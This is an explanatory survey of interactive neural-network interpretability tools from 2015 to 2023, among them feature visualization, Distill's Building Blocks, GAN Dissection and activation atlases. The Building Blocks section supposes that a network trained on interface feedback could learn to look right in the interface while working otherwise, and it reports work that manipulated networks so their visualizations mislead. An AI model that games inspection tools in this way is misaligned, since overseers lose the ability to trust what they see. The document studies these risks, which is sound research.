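# Interactive tools for looking inside neural networks, from Distill's 2018 interfaces to OpenAI's 2023 neuron viewer

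## What these tools display and where they came from

Interactive interpretability tools are web pages and notebook programs for looking inside a neural network. A person picks one part of the network and sees the images or passages of text that it responds to most strongly. Some tools also let the person change that part and watch how the output changes. Distill, an online machine learning journal, published some of the best-known examples in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI followed in 2020 with a public catalogue of neurons in image networks. In 2023 it released a viewer for its language model GPT-2 XL, with short descriptions of the neurons written by another model. Other groups built tools for language models in the years between.

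People need such tools because training doesn't label the numbers it sets inside a neural network. A programmer chooses the general layout, and training then adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of AlexNet, a widely used image classifier with 60 million of these numbers.

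### Neurons, activations and channels

A neuron is one computing unit of a network. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number learned in training), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the colours of the pixels and the last gives a score for each category. The tools let users look inside the layers in between, which are called hidden layers.

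Convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, apply the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the activations of one layer as a cube, with two axes for horizontal and vertical position and a third for the channels. Each cell holds the activation of one neuron. A slice through all channels at one position shows everything the layer detects there, and a slice through all positions for one channel maps where that detector responds. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues used, a close relative of AlexNet, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 cells, which makes 43,264 activations for a single photograph.

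The neurons in a channel share their weights, so researchers often call the whole channel a "neuron", and an icon for "a neuron" in an image tool usually represents a channel. Channels in deeper layers detect more complex features. Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that GoogLeNet, the image classifier behind much of the Distill work, detects edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

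### Neurons in a transformer

A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that add to them. Each layer has two blocks. The first contains several attention heads, each of which sets how much a token draws on other tokens. In "The dog chased its tail", a head might carry information from "dog" to the position of "its". In GPT-2, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

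The second block, the feed-forward block, handles each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a simple function to each unit, and compresses the result back to the original width. People usually call the units of this hidden layer the language model's neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, puts their number in GPT-2 at 307,000, which fits the largest version of the model. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

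A language model applies the same neurons at every token position, as a convolutional network does at every image position, so a layer's activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. A feed-forward neuron receives the vector of only one token, but its activation can depend on earlier text because attention heads have already moved information into that vector. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. A viewer for language models has to show the surrounding passage because the token on which such a neuron fires doesn't explain the activation by itself.

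### Real examples and synthesized images

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the network over a large collection of images or texts, record the neuron's activation on each one, and display the inputs with the highest values, called its top-activating examples. The method works for any kind of network and shows real inputs.

The images that activate a neuron most show only its strongest responses. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine strongest images all centred on dog faces. The same channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in a test photograph, which a person who studied only those nine images would have missed. Features that appear together are also hard to separate. If every top image shows a dog on grass, the neuron may respond to the dog, the grass or the two together.

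Feature visualization deals with correlation by constructing an image that activates a chosen neuron or channel. The program starts from random noise, runs the network on it and reads the activation. Then it computes the gradient, which is how much a tiny change in each pixel would raise or lower the activation, and adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Repeating this step many times is called gradient ascent. Gradient ascent alone fails because it produces an image full of noise and fine meaningless patterns, even though the network responds strongly to it, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in the Distill article *Feature Visualization*.

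The remedy is regularization, which means pushing the image toward something more like a photograph as the ascent goes on. Yosinski and colleagues write one step of the procedure as

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here x is the image, a is the activation, ∂a/∂x is the gradient, η is the size of the step, and r is an operation that returns a slightly tidier version of the image. They tried four such operations:

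- shrinking all pixel values a little, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate;
- blurring, which removes fine high-frequency patterns;
- setting faint pixels to zero;
- setting to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation.

Each of the four helped somewhat, and combinations helped more. They tried 300 random settings of all four together and kept four of those settings, each with its own visual style. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up.

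With too little regularization, the picture is illegible. With a great deal, such as when a second network trained on photographs generates the image, the picture looks realistic, but nobody can be sure which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that searching a collection of real photographs is at the strongest end of the same scale and brings misleading correlations.

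A synthesized image can also mislead, because a single run yields only one extreme example, so synthesized images and real examples are best used to check each other. For one GoogLeNet unit, the basic method produced eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Generating several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another, produced some without eyes, and the feature they all shared was fur texture. Real examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

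Tools for language models have relied mostly on top-activating passages because gradient ascent is harder to apply to text than to images. It can change a pixel's brightness in small steps, but tokens are discrete, so it can't gradually change one word into another.

### Attribution and polysemantic neurons

Attribution estimates how much one part of the input or the network contributed to another part or to the output. Its most familiar form is the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to a photograph's classification. Unlike feature visualization, which characterizes a neuron in general, attribution describes what happened on one particular input. In 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought that no available attribution method was clearly the right one.

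A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* takes such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. An alternative is a direction in activation space, or a weighted combination of many neurons. The article reports that random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than single neurons.

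Neurons in language models can also respond to several patterns. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. A display that gives each neuron one picture or one phrase can miss some of these patterns. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticizes existing automated methods for assuming that each neuron encodes a single concept, and both it and *NeuronScope* (2026) propose ways to describe several patterns per neuron.

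### Three forerunners

The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015, ran an image classifier on live webcam video. It showed a whole layer at once, so the fifth layer appeared as a grid of 256 small grey activation maps. When the user selected a channel, other panels showed its map enlarged, nine synthesized images, and the nine training images that activated it most, along with the parts of those images that caused the response. The user could then test a guess about what the channel detected by holding something up to the camera.

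One channel responded to faces, and kept responding as people changed their distance, pose and lighting. It also responded to a cat and to lions, although the nine images that activated it most were all of humans. The network's training data had no category for faces. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect them because faces help in identifying other things. The live view also showed that when no familiar object was in view, camera noise made the category scores jump about, while the fifth layer stayed much steadier. A set of still photographs would hardly have shown this. The software was open source and accepted other networks built with Caffe, a software package of the time. Users could change a network's input but not the network itself.

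*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is a tool for recurrent networks, which were the common choice for text before transformers. These networks read one word at a time and carry forward a vector that they update at each word. The tool plots every number in that vector as a line running along the sentence. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the numbers that stay above the threshold for the whole phrase. The user can also require those numbers to fall below the threshold just before or after the phrase. The tool then searches the whole text collection for other passages where mostly the same numbers are high, and lists the 50 closest matches, optionally coloured by part of speech.

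In a network that had learned to predict the next word in newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues cautioned that the tool could supply clues but not confirm a hypothesis. They then analysed all the phrases statistically outside the tool and found that noun and verb phrases did separate. In text, they rarely found a single number with a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas, so the tool relied mainly on groups of numbers that the user selected. They also tried starting with an overview of all the data, but it revealed little.

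The site drew about 5,600 visitors in its first week, but over 300 days only about 10 percent of users tried the online demo. Most of those kept to the examples from the introductory video.

Neither tool could show that a unit caused anything. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem in networks that generate images. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to turn random numbers into pictures by competing with a second network, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Bau and colleagues first looked for channels that matched objects. They used a separate segmentation model to mark the pixels of a generated picture that showed, for instance, a table. They then measured how much of that region overlapped with the area where a channel was active, and divided the overlap by the total area the two covered. One channel in a generator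 of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables that varied widely in colour, material and viewpoint.

A match of this kind is still only a correlation, so they forced channels off (to zero) or on (to a fixed high value) and measured how much of the object vanished or appeared. An object tended to depend on more than one channel, so they used optimization to find the set with the largest effect. Turning off 20 of the 512 channels in one layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated images of conference rooms, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs only shrank or thinned out.

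Their web demo, GANPaint, let visitors use these switches themselves. Each button, such as "door" or "brick", stood for a set of 20 neurons, and visitors turned that set on or off in the part of the picture where they scribbled. According to the project page for *GAN Dissection* (2019), a door added to a building had a size and style that suited the surrounding wall, but switching on the same neurons in the sky usually did nothing, evidently because later layers cancelled the change. A follow-up, GANpaint Studio, let people upload and edit their own pictures, MIT News reported.

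Users could also reduce defects in generated images by switching off the channels that caused them. A person could find 20 such channels in about ten minutes by viewing the ten strongest images for each channel. Switching them off cut a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Top images were less reliable for naming channels. In a generator of living rooms, people who saw the top 20 images for one channel called it "sofa", but the automatic method labeled it "ceiling" based on a sample of 1,000 images, because the channel was active on many ceilings further down the ranking. The automatic method, however, could name only things the segmentation model had a label for.

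Four questions bring out how the later tools differ from these and from one another:

- What unit does the tool show: a neuron, a channel, an attention head, or some combination of them?
- How does the unit get a meaning? The tool may offer real examples, a synthesized image or a written description, or leave the interpretation to the user.
- Can the user intervene, and if so, on the input alone or on the activations inside?
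- Who can run it? A web page with stored results needs only a browser but covers only the models its makers chose, while a program that accepts any model requires someone able to install it and load the model.

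## Distill's Building Blocks: combining methods in one interface (2018)

Feature visualization doesn't show whether a channel mattered for a particular photograph, and attribution identifies the channel only by a number. *Feature Visualization* named these two methods as the main threads of interpretability research in November 2017. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined them in a series of interactive diagrams about GoogLeNet.

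Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors thought machine learning researchers had developed powerful methods, but one at a time and with little attention to how people would use them. In their view, researchers in human-computer interaction had built rich interfaces without engaging deeply with those methods.

Distill let the authors publish working interfaces instead of screenshots. Its articles were interactive publications with no traditional abstract, according to the ML Anthology's page for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and readers could hover over and click the diagrams. The authors also released Lucid, a software library for producing feature visualizations, along with notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code. Google promised in its post announcing the paper that anyone could open a notebook in a browser and reproduce a figure by clicking a button, without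 installing anything.

All the diagrams use GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the authors said they did not know why. They supplied code for trying the methods on other networks, but their published examples come from this favourable case.

### The semantic dictionary

The first interface, the semantic dictionary, lets a user point at a position in a photograph, such as a puppy's ear, and see the channels that respond most strongly there. It lists the channels from largest activation to smallest, each with a synthesized image of what it responds to and a bar showing its activation. In Google's post on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan explained the benefit by comparing "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which means nothing even to an expert, with "the floppy ear detector fired".

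The researchers did most of the computing in advance by synthesizing one image for every channel, which takes a few hours on a graphics processor. For a new photograph, the program only has to run the network once, sort the activations at each position and look up the stored images. The released code lists the four strongest channels at each position.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argues for showing neurons as pictures because reducing them to words loses information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which appear to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them, and the label "floppy ear" would merge them. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn patterns that are alien to people, and the paper argues that language would fail entirely for these.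 It prefers canonical examples, meaning typical instances in the medium that the network works on, such as images for an image network and probably sound clips for an audio network.

Doing without words is hard, however. Building Blocks refers to "floppy ear" and "dog snout" throughout, since a reader can't easily discuss a channel, or search for it, using only its picture. And a picture avoids the losses of language only if it represents the channel accurately.

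### Activation grids

A semantic dictionary covers one position at a time. The activation grid shows a whole photograph at once by replacing it with a mosaic of synthesized images, one for each position. Each tile represents all the channels at its position. To make a tile, the program takes the list of activations at that position and uses gradient ascent to find an image that produces a similar mixture as strongly as possible. In mixed4d, a layer a little past the middle of GoogLeNet, the grid has 196 tiles.

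Comparing grids from several layers shows the progression from edges to parts of objects within a single photograph. In a plain grid, tiles are the same size whether the network's response is weak or strong, so "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also includes a version in which tiles are larger where the activations are larger overall.

One of the released notebooks, *Activation Grids*, describes a problem with the simplest way of making the tiles. If the program synthesizes each tile separately, a dog's snout may face left in one and right in the next. An improved version builds each tile from a part of its own and a part shared with tiles for similar activations. Every tile can still become any image, but the shared part makes it easier for similar tiles to look alike. Some of the continuity a viewer sees across a finished grid therefore comes from how the program draws it.

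### Attribution between layers

The dictionary and the grid show what the network detects, but not how this affects the classification. For that the authors used a simple attribution rule:

attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is a neuron's activation, y is the score for a class such as "Labrador retriever", and ∂y/∂a is the gradient, or how fast the score rises as the activation rises. The following invented numbers show how the rule works for three channels at one position:

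| Channel | Activation | Gradient of the Labrador score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Pointed ear | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The fur channel fires most strongly, but the floppy-ear channel contributes more to the score, and the pointed-ear channel lowers it. A semantic dictionary would put fur first, whereas a list sorted by attribution would put the floppy ear first. The three attributions add up to 1.8, the attribution of the position as a whole.

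The rule is a linear approximation. It assumes the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero, which is often untrue in a network with many layers. The authors expected others to replace it with better methods.

They first applied the rule to positions. They considered pixels, the unit of an ordinary saliency map, a poor choice for attribution because a pixel means little without its neighbours and its value shifts with trivial changes such as brightness. They instead calculated attribution from each position in a hidden layer, so that a user could ask whether the floppy ear detected there was important, rather than the colour of a single pixel.

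They did this for all 1,000 of GoogLeNet's classes at once. Since 1,000 numbers at every position are too many to read, they compressed each list into a colour and laid the colours over the activation grid. Hovering over a position shows the classes it supports most and highlights the related positions in other hidden layers. This works across layers because the same rule applies when y is an activation in a later layer rather than a class score. The user can then trace how detections in one layer contribute to those in the next.

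The gradients need cleaning first because GoogLeNet's max-pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, produce noise and checkerboard patterns in the maps. "Building Blocks" spreads the gradient over each neighbourhood in proportion to the activations and cancels the checkerboards, so its coloured maps are smoother than the unmodified rule would make them.

A sum over all channels at one position can't show which channel was responsible. The next diagram therefore adds up attribution by channel, across all positions, and shows the icons of the channels that contributed most to the output. Hovering over an icon displays the classes that channel supports and a heatmap of where it fired in the photograph. Clicking the icon brings up the channels in lower layers that contributed to it and those in higher layers that it supports.

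Both ways of adding up lose information. Knowing both that a floppy-ear channel helped and where it fired is more useful than knowing only one. Showing every neuron separately would avoid this loss, but a layer has tens of thousands of neurons, and inspecting even its hundreds of channels could take hours.

### Cutting thousands of neurons to a few groups

The authors dealt with this by looking for neurons that act together. They laid out a layer's activations as a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then split the table into a few groups by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). A toy table with four positions and four channels shows the idea:

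| Position | Floppy ear | Snout | Whiskers | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Two patterns are enough to rebuild it: (2, 1, 0, 0), which a person might call "dog", and (0, 0, 1, 3), or "cat". Position 1 is three times the dog pattern, position 2 is the dog pattern itself, and position 3 is twice the cat pattern. Position 4, perhaps where the animals touch, is the sum of the two patterns.

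In general, NMF approximates a table A as a product:

A ≈ S × C

S gives the amount of each group at every position, and C gives the mixture of channels that makes up each group. The user chooses the number of groups. The program searches for the S and C, with no negative numbers in either, whose product comes closest to the original table, usually by minimizing the squared error.

If negative numbers were allowed, the patterns (2, 1, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −1, −3) would also rebuild the toy table exactly. Position 1 is one and a half times their sum, and position 3 is the first minus the second. But these patterns stand for "both animals" and "dog minus cat", which are harder to interpret. Forbidding negative numbers makes NMF a less efficient summary, but the authors had the impression that its groups seemed more independent and meaningful, though they did not measure this.

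In a real layer with 196 positions and about 500 channels, the table has about 98,000 activations. Six groups need only about 4,200 numbers, 1,176 for their positions and about 3,000 for their mixtures. The user sees only six coloured regions over the photograph, each with a synthesized image for its group.

One demonstration does this for mixed4d with a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, using six groups to summarize the evidence for each animal. The two leftmost groups each have an attribution of about 3.75 to "Labrador retriever" and a slightly negative one to "tiger cat". The rightmost group has −2.1 for the Labrador and 0.8 for the cat.

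The user has to start again with every photograph, however, because the program calculates new groups for each one, and they wouldn't suit another image. Users can learn a channel's icon in the semantic dictionary and recognize it later, but they can't do this with a group. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" pointed to research on directions that keep their meaning across images, and suggested that these would be better for comparing several images or models.

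The groups also depend on what is factorized. Factorizing activations summarizes what the network detected, factorizing gradients summarizes what would change its output, and factorizing attributions summarizes what caused its present output. The authors mostly used activations. For a diagram spanning several layers, they adjusted the method so that groups in earlier layers would combine into those in later ones, though they weren't confident this was the best way. Ecco, a 2021 notebook tool, also used NMF to group neurons in language models.

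### A grammar of interfaces

By this point *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has combined a handful of methods in half a dozen ways. The authors proposed a small grammar for describing such combinations and finding new ones. They illustrated it with the diagram at the top of their article, which helps a user see why the network might classify a picture as a Labrador retriever rather than a tiger cat:

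| Part of the grammar | Meaning | In the Labrador diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The layers on display and the units into which the designer divides them | The channels of mixed4d |
| Content | The quantity on display | Activations and attribution |
| Style of presentation | The form in which the user sees it | A synthesized image for each channel, and a heatmap |
| Operations | Steps that filter the content or carry it over to another substrate | Selecting channels by their attribution to the classes, and moving from a channel to its positions on hover |

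Changing one part produces a different interface. Replacing channels with positions as the substrate gives something like the spatial attribution diagram, and replacing channels with NMF groups gives the summary of six regions.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also used the grammar to suggest interfaces that nobody had built. Koh and Liang had published a method in 2017 for estimating which training examples influenced a network's output. If training examples were added as another substrate, a user could ask which ones caused the floppy-ear channel to fire as it does, or which ones made that channel count toward "Labrador retriever". Another suggestion was to compare two networks by matching their most similar neurons. The grammar makes it easy to list such possibilities, but a designer can't use it to predict which would help anyone.

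The article also suggests adding the network's weights as a substrate, so that people could change the network as well as inspect it. None of the article's interfaces allows this. The Labrador diagram estimates each channel's contribution, but users can't check the estimate by switching the channel off, as they can in GANPaint.

### How far to trust the diagrams

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" has a section on the reliability of its interfaces, which raises two main concerns. One is whether a neuron has a consistent meaning that its icon represents accurately. In earlier work on GoogLeNet, the authors had found many neurons that seemed to have a consistent meaning, but polysemantic neurons have more than one. They suggested showing several varied images for such a neuron, or building the dictionary from combinations of neurons that separate the meanings better. They thought a detector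 could be useful without being flawless, and that its mistakes could be interesting in themselves.

The other concern was attribution. When two inputs interact, the credit each deserves can depend on the order in which they change, a problem that *Building Blocks* called path dependence. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, y = a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3. If both start at zero and a rises first, the score stays at zero until b rises, so b gets credit for all 6 points. If b rises first, a gets all the credit. The article's rule gives 6 points to each, for a total of 12, twice the actual score.

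The authors thought attribution between neighbouring layers was sound because the relationship between them is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they relied on experience. Attributions from high-level features to the output had seemed much more consistent than attributions to the input pixels, so they did not believe that path dependence dominated. They suggested that an interface could show how path-dependent its attributions were, but did not build such an interface.

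An interface can also mislead when everything it shows is correct. For example, a list of the four strongest channels can suggest that the rest don't matter, although many small contributions may add up to a large one. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" aimed to display information in a way that wouldn't lead users to wrong conclusions about what was left out, and acknowledged that its own interfaces had room to improve in this respect.

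"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" describes a more serious danger in using the interfaces to train networks. People might give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions themselves, which could help with problems such as discrimination that are hard to spot in any single output. But training would then reward the network for looking right in the interface, and it might learn to do so while working in some other way. An interface that was reliable for inspecting an ordinary network could fail on one trained this way.

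Later work showed that icons don't always reflect a network's behaviour. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that their synthesized images showed something irrelevant, in one case the Mona Lisa, while their classification of photographs hardly changed. The researchers also found a milder problem in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They compared the activations that a class's synthesized image produced in each layer with those produced by real photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as activations from photographs of unrelated things, and they became more similar only in later layers.

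That comparison used images for the final layer's class units, whose meaning is already known, rather than for the middle-layer channels in the semantic dictionary. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a network processes a synthesized image the same way it processes the photographs that image is supposed to explain. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using such images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them.

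### Whether the images help people

The 2018 article reported no experiment with users. It showed what a person could see in the diagrams but did not measure whether anyone understood GoogLeNet better after using them.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the synthesized images on the same network. They showed participants reference images for a channel, then two new photographs, and asked which would activate the channel strongly. In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82 percent of the time after seeing synthesized images and 92 percent after seeing real photographs that activated the channel, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs.

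A semantic dictionary shows only one image per channel. In one condition of a second experiment with 23 people, Borowski and colleagues showed a single reference image, and accuracy fell to 65 percent for synthesized images and 73 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants differed greatly on how easy the synthesized images were to interpret, which weakens the idea that a picture communicates a channel's meaning without the ambiguity of words.

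The test may have favoured photographs because participants had to make predictions about other photographs from the same collection. Correlations in that collection, which synthesized images are meant to avoid, could therefore lead people to a correct answer.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task where synthesized images should have benefited from being free of such correlations. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more, which requires some idea of what the channel responds to in the photograph. Crowdsourced participants were right 60 percent of the time with no reference images and 67 percent with synthesized ones. They scored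 66 to 67 percent with photographs and the other alternatives, so the synthesized images had no clear advantage in this task either.

Both experiments support part of the argument for canonical examples, since images helped people predict what a channel would do. But real images helped at least as much as synthesized ones, and neither experiment compared images with words. Participants also did not have the heatmaps, attributions or neuron groups that the 2018 diagrams combined with the icons.

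## Activation atlases: a map of what a layer represents (2019)

An activation grid covers one photograph, so a person would have to look through a great many grids to see everything a layer can represent. Icons for single channels cover the whole layer, but a network rarely uses one channel alone. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI compared channels to the letters of the alphabet. A person learns far more about English by seeing the words people make from the 26 letters than by seeing the letters alone. The researchers wanted to put a layer's common combinations of channels on a single page.

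Andrej Karpathy had made a related picture in 2014 by placing photographs with similar activations close together. A viewer has to guess which feature neighbouring photographs share. An activation atlas keeps the arrangement but replaces the photographs with synthesized images of the activations.

### How the program builds an atlas

The published atlases again use GoogLeNet, under its other name, InceptionV1. Making one takes five steps:

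1. Run the network on a million photographs chosen at random from ImageNet, its training collection. In each photograph, pick one random position away from the edges and record the activations of all the layer's channels there. The result is a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each.
2. Give every vector a place on a flat page, with similar vectors close together, using a program such as UMAP or t-SNE.
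3. Draw a grid over the page and average the vectors that fall within each cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each average and place it in its cell, if desired at a larger size where the cell contains more vectors.
5. Estimate how much each cell contributes to each of the 1,000 classes, and label it with the class it supports most.

The whole process takes between several minutes and several hours. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough.

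UMAP and t-SNE are the standard programs for drawing data with hundreds of dimensions in two dimensions. Both move all the points around the page until the arrangement settles, rather than using a formula to turn each vector into a position. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a physical system in which neighbours in the original space attract each other while all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter. Both programs give much more weight to keeping each point's nearest neighbours close than to preserving larger distances.

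The images in the fourth step come from gradient ascent, with a modified objective:

score = (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

Here v is the cell's average vector, h is the vector of activations that the synthesized image produces at one position, and cos(h, v) is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The usual objective is the dot product h · v alone, which also grows with the length of h, so an image can score well by producing very strong activations that only roughly match the direction of v.

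Suppose v has length 1. One image produces a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5, for a dot product of 5. Another produces a vector of length 4 with a cosine of 0.9, for a dot product of 3.6. With n = 2, the scores become 1.25 and about 2.9, so the second image, whose vector is closer in direction to v, now scores higher. A higher n gives more weight to the angle. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, used a power of four when they applied the method to other networks.

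The atlas team also whitened the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. This improved the images, though the team did not fully understand why.

Each cell's class label is based on the average attribution of all the vectors in the cell, calculated with the rule from "The Building Blocks of Interpretability". The same activation can affect the output differently depending on what surrounds it in the photograph, so a label describes a tendency. In early layers, the attributions are so small that the top class is fairly arbitrary.

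### What the user sees

The main example is an atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network. Animal heads fill the top left. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gives way to beaches and water. The other side has many variations of text, with people above. Round food, sorted mostly by colour, is between the people and the animals.

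The labels are often less obvious than the pictures. Cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion", because the network uses a watery background as evidence for sea animals. ImageNet has very few classes for people, yet the atlas has a region of people, labeled with things they use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Skin colour in this region is uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were the cause.

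Users can also compare layers. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals. By mixed4b people and animals have separated, and in mixed4c the regions have become narrower "peninsulas". Some features merge in later layers. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, a single cell combines them.

### From a whole layer to two classes

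To study one class, the user can fade each image according to how little it contributes to that class. For "fireboat", the atlas of mixed4d shows three main clusters, which contain windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", and they remain visible when the user switches to "streetcar". The two classes differ largely in their background, which is water for a fireboat and buildings for a streetcar. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that they had cherry-picked these clusters. The attributions are also rougher in mixed4d than in mixed5b, which feeds the class scores directly.

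A class activation atlas removes the other activations and makes a new layout from the rest. The team usually preferred t-SNE for this, perhaps because the data was sparser. Carter's blog post for Google (2019) includes a class atlas for "red fox" that shows pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds.

The choice of filter affects which activations appear. One filter keeps only activations that support the chosen class more than any other class. For "snorkel", this would leave out fish, which support fish classes more strongly but still help the network recognize snorkelers. Another filter keeps every activation that contributes enough to the chosen class, so it includes fish.

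The researchers used the second filter to compare pairs of similar classes. An activation's horizontal position shows which of the two classes it supports more, and t-SNE places similar activations at similar heights. When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same combination of channels also appeared in the shark's atlas for mixed5b, where it supported "baseball" more than any other class. They concluded that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

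This suggested an experiment that anyone could do with a photo editor. The researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top class changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the top class became "baseball".

Two other comparisons suggested similar tricks. In a comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", something round and metallic on the "scuba diver" side strongly supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used its locomotive detectors to find air tanks. In a comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the "wok" side. This case differs from the baseball because noodles don't resemble a wok. The researchers suspected that the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. OpenAI's announcement of the atlases called this a correlation without a causal connection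 to the right answer, and compared it to the errors behind unfair or biased decisions.

### Testing the patches

A single edited photograph could be a lucky choice, so the team tested ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the class it was meant to disrupt. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two in five images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the best size for each image. OpenAI reported a success rate of 45 percent for the noodles and up to 93 percent for some patches that exploited a shared detector.

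A patch also covers part of the photograph, so it might work just by hiding evidence for the original class. The researchers therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise. This comparison controls for hiding, but it can't confirm their account of the detector, because a picture of a baseball changes many activations at once. Suppressing the suspected combination of channels inside the network would be a more direct test, but the atlas doesn't allow that.

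The patches were weak attacks. Carter and colleagues reported that adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool a network, were "far more effective" and much more reliable. They added that many comparisons between classes revealed no usable patch, that they had tested only one model, and that a systematic search would probably find such patches better than browsing an atlas. Their patches were interesting because people had worked them out from a picture of the network's hidden layers, without knowing beforehand that these weaknesses existed. This is stronger evidence for an interface than the 2018 diagrams had, because the user's guess led to a prediction that could have failed.

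### What the atlas leaves out

An atlas contains only activations that occur in the sample. A feature that appears in few of the million photographs can be lost when activations are averaged, and a different collection of photographs would give a different map. The researchers sampled the training set to learn what the network had learned to recognize there. They also suggested using an atlas to summarize an unfamiliar collection of images.

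The grid groups data much like the bars of a histogram. Large cells can average away an important feature, and no cell size is right for every part of the map. Some of the article's later diagrams therefore use smaller cells as the user zooms in.

Averaging also depends on the layout, since vectors in the same cell are close on the page but may not be close in the original space. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) warned in *TopoAct* that this can introduce errors. Their tool groups activations in the original space and draws the groups as a network of linked nodes, whose branches and loops users can follow. The atlas team had tried grouping the original vectors with standard clustering methods such as k-means, but found the resulting images subjectively worse. Clearer images are easier to use, but they don't show that the groups are more faithful to the network.

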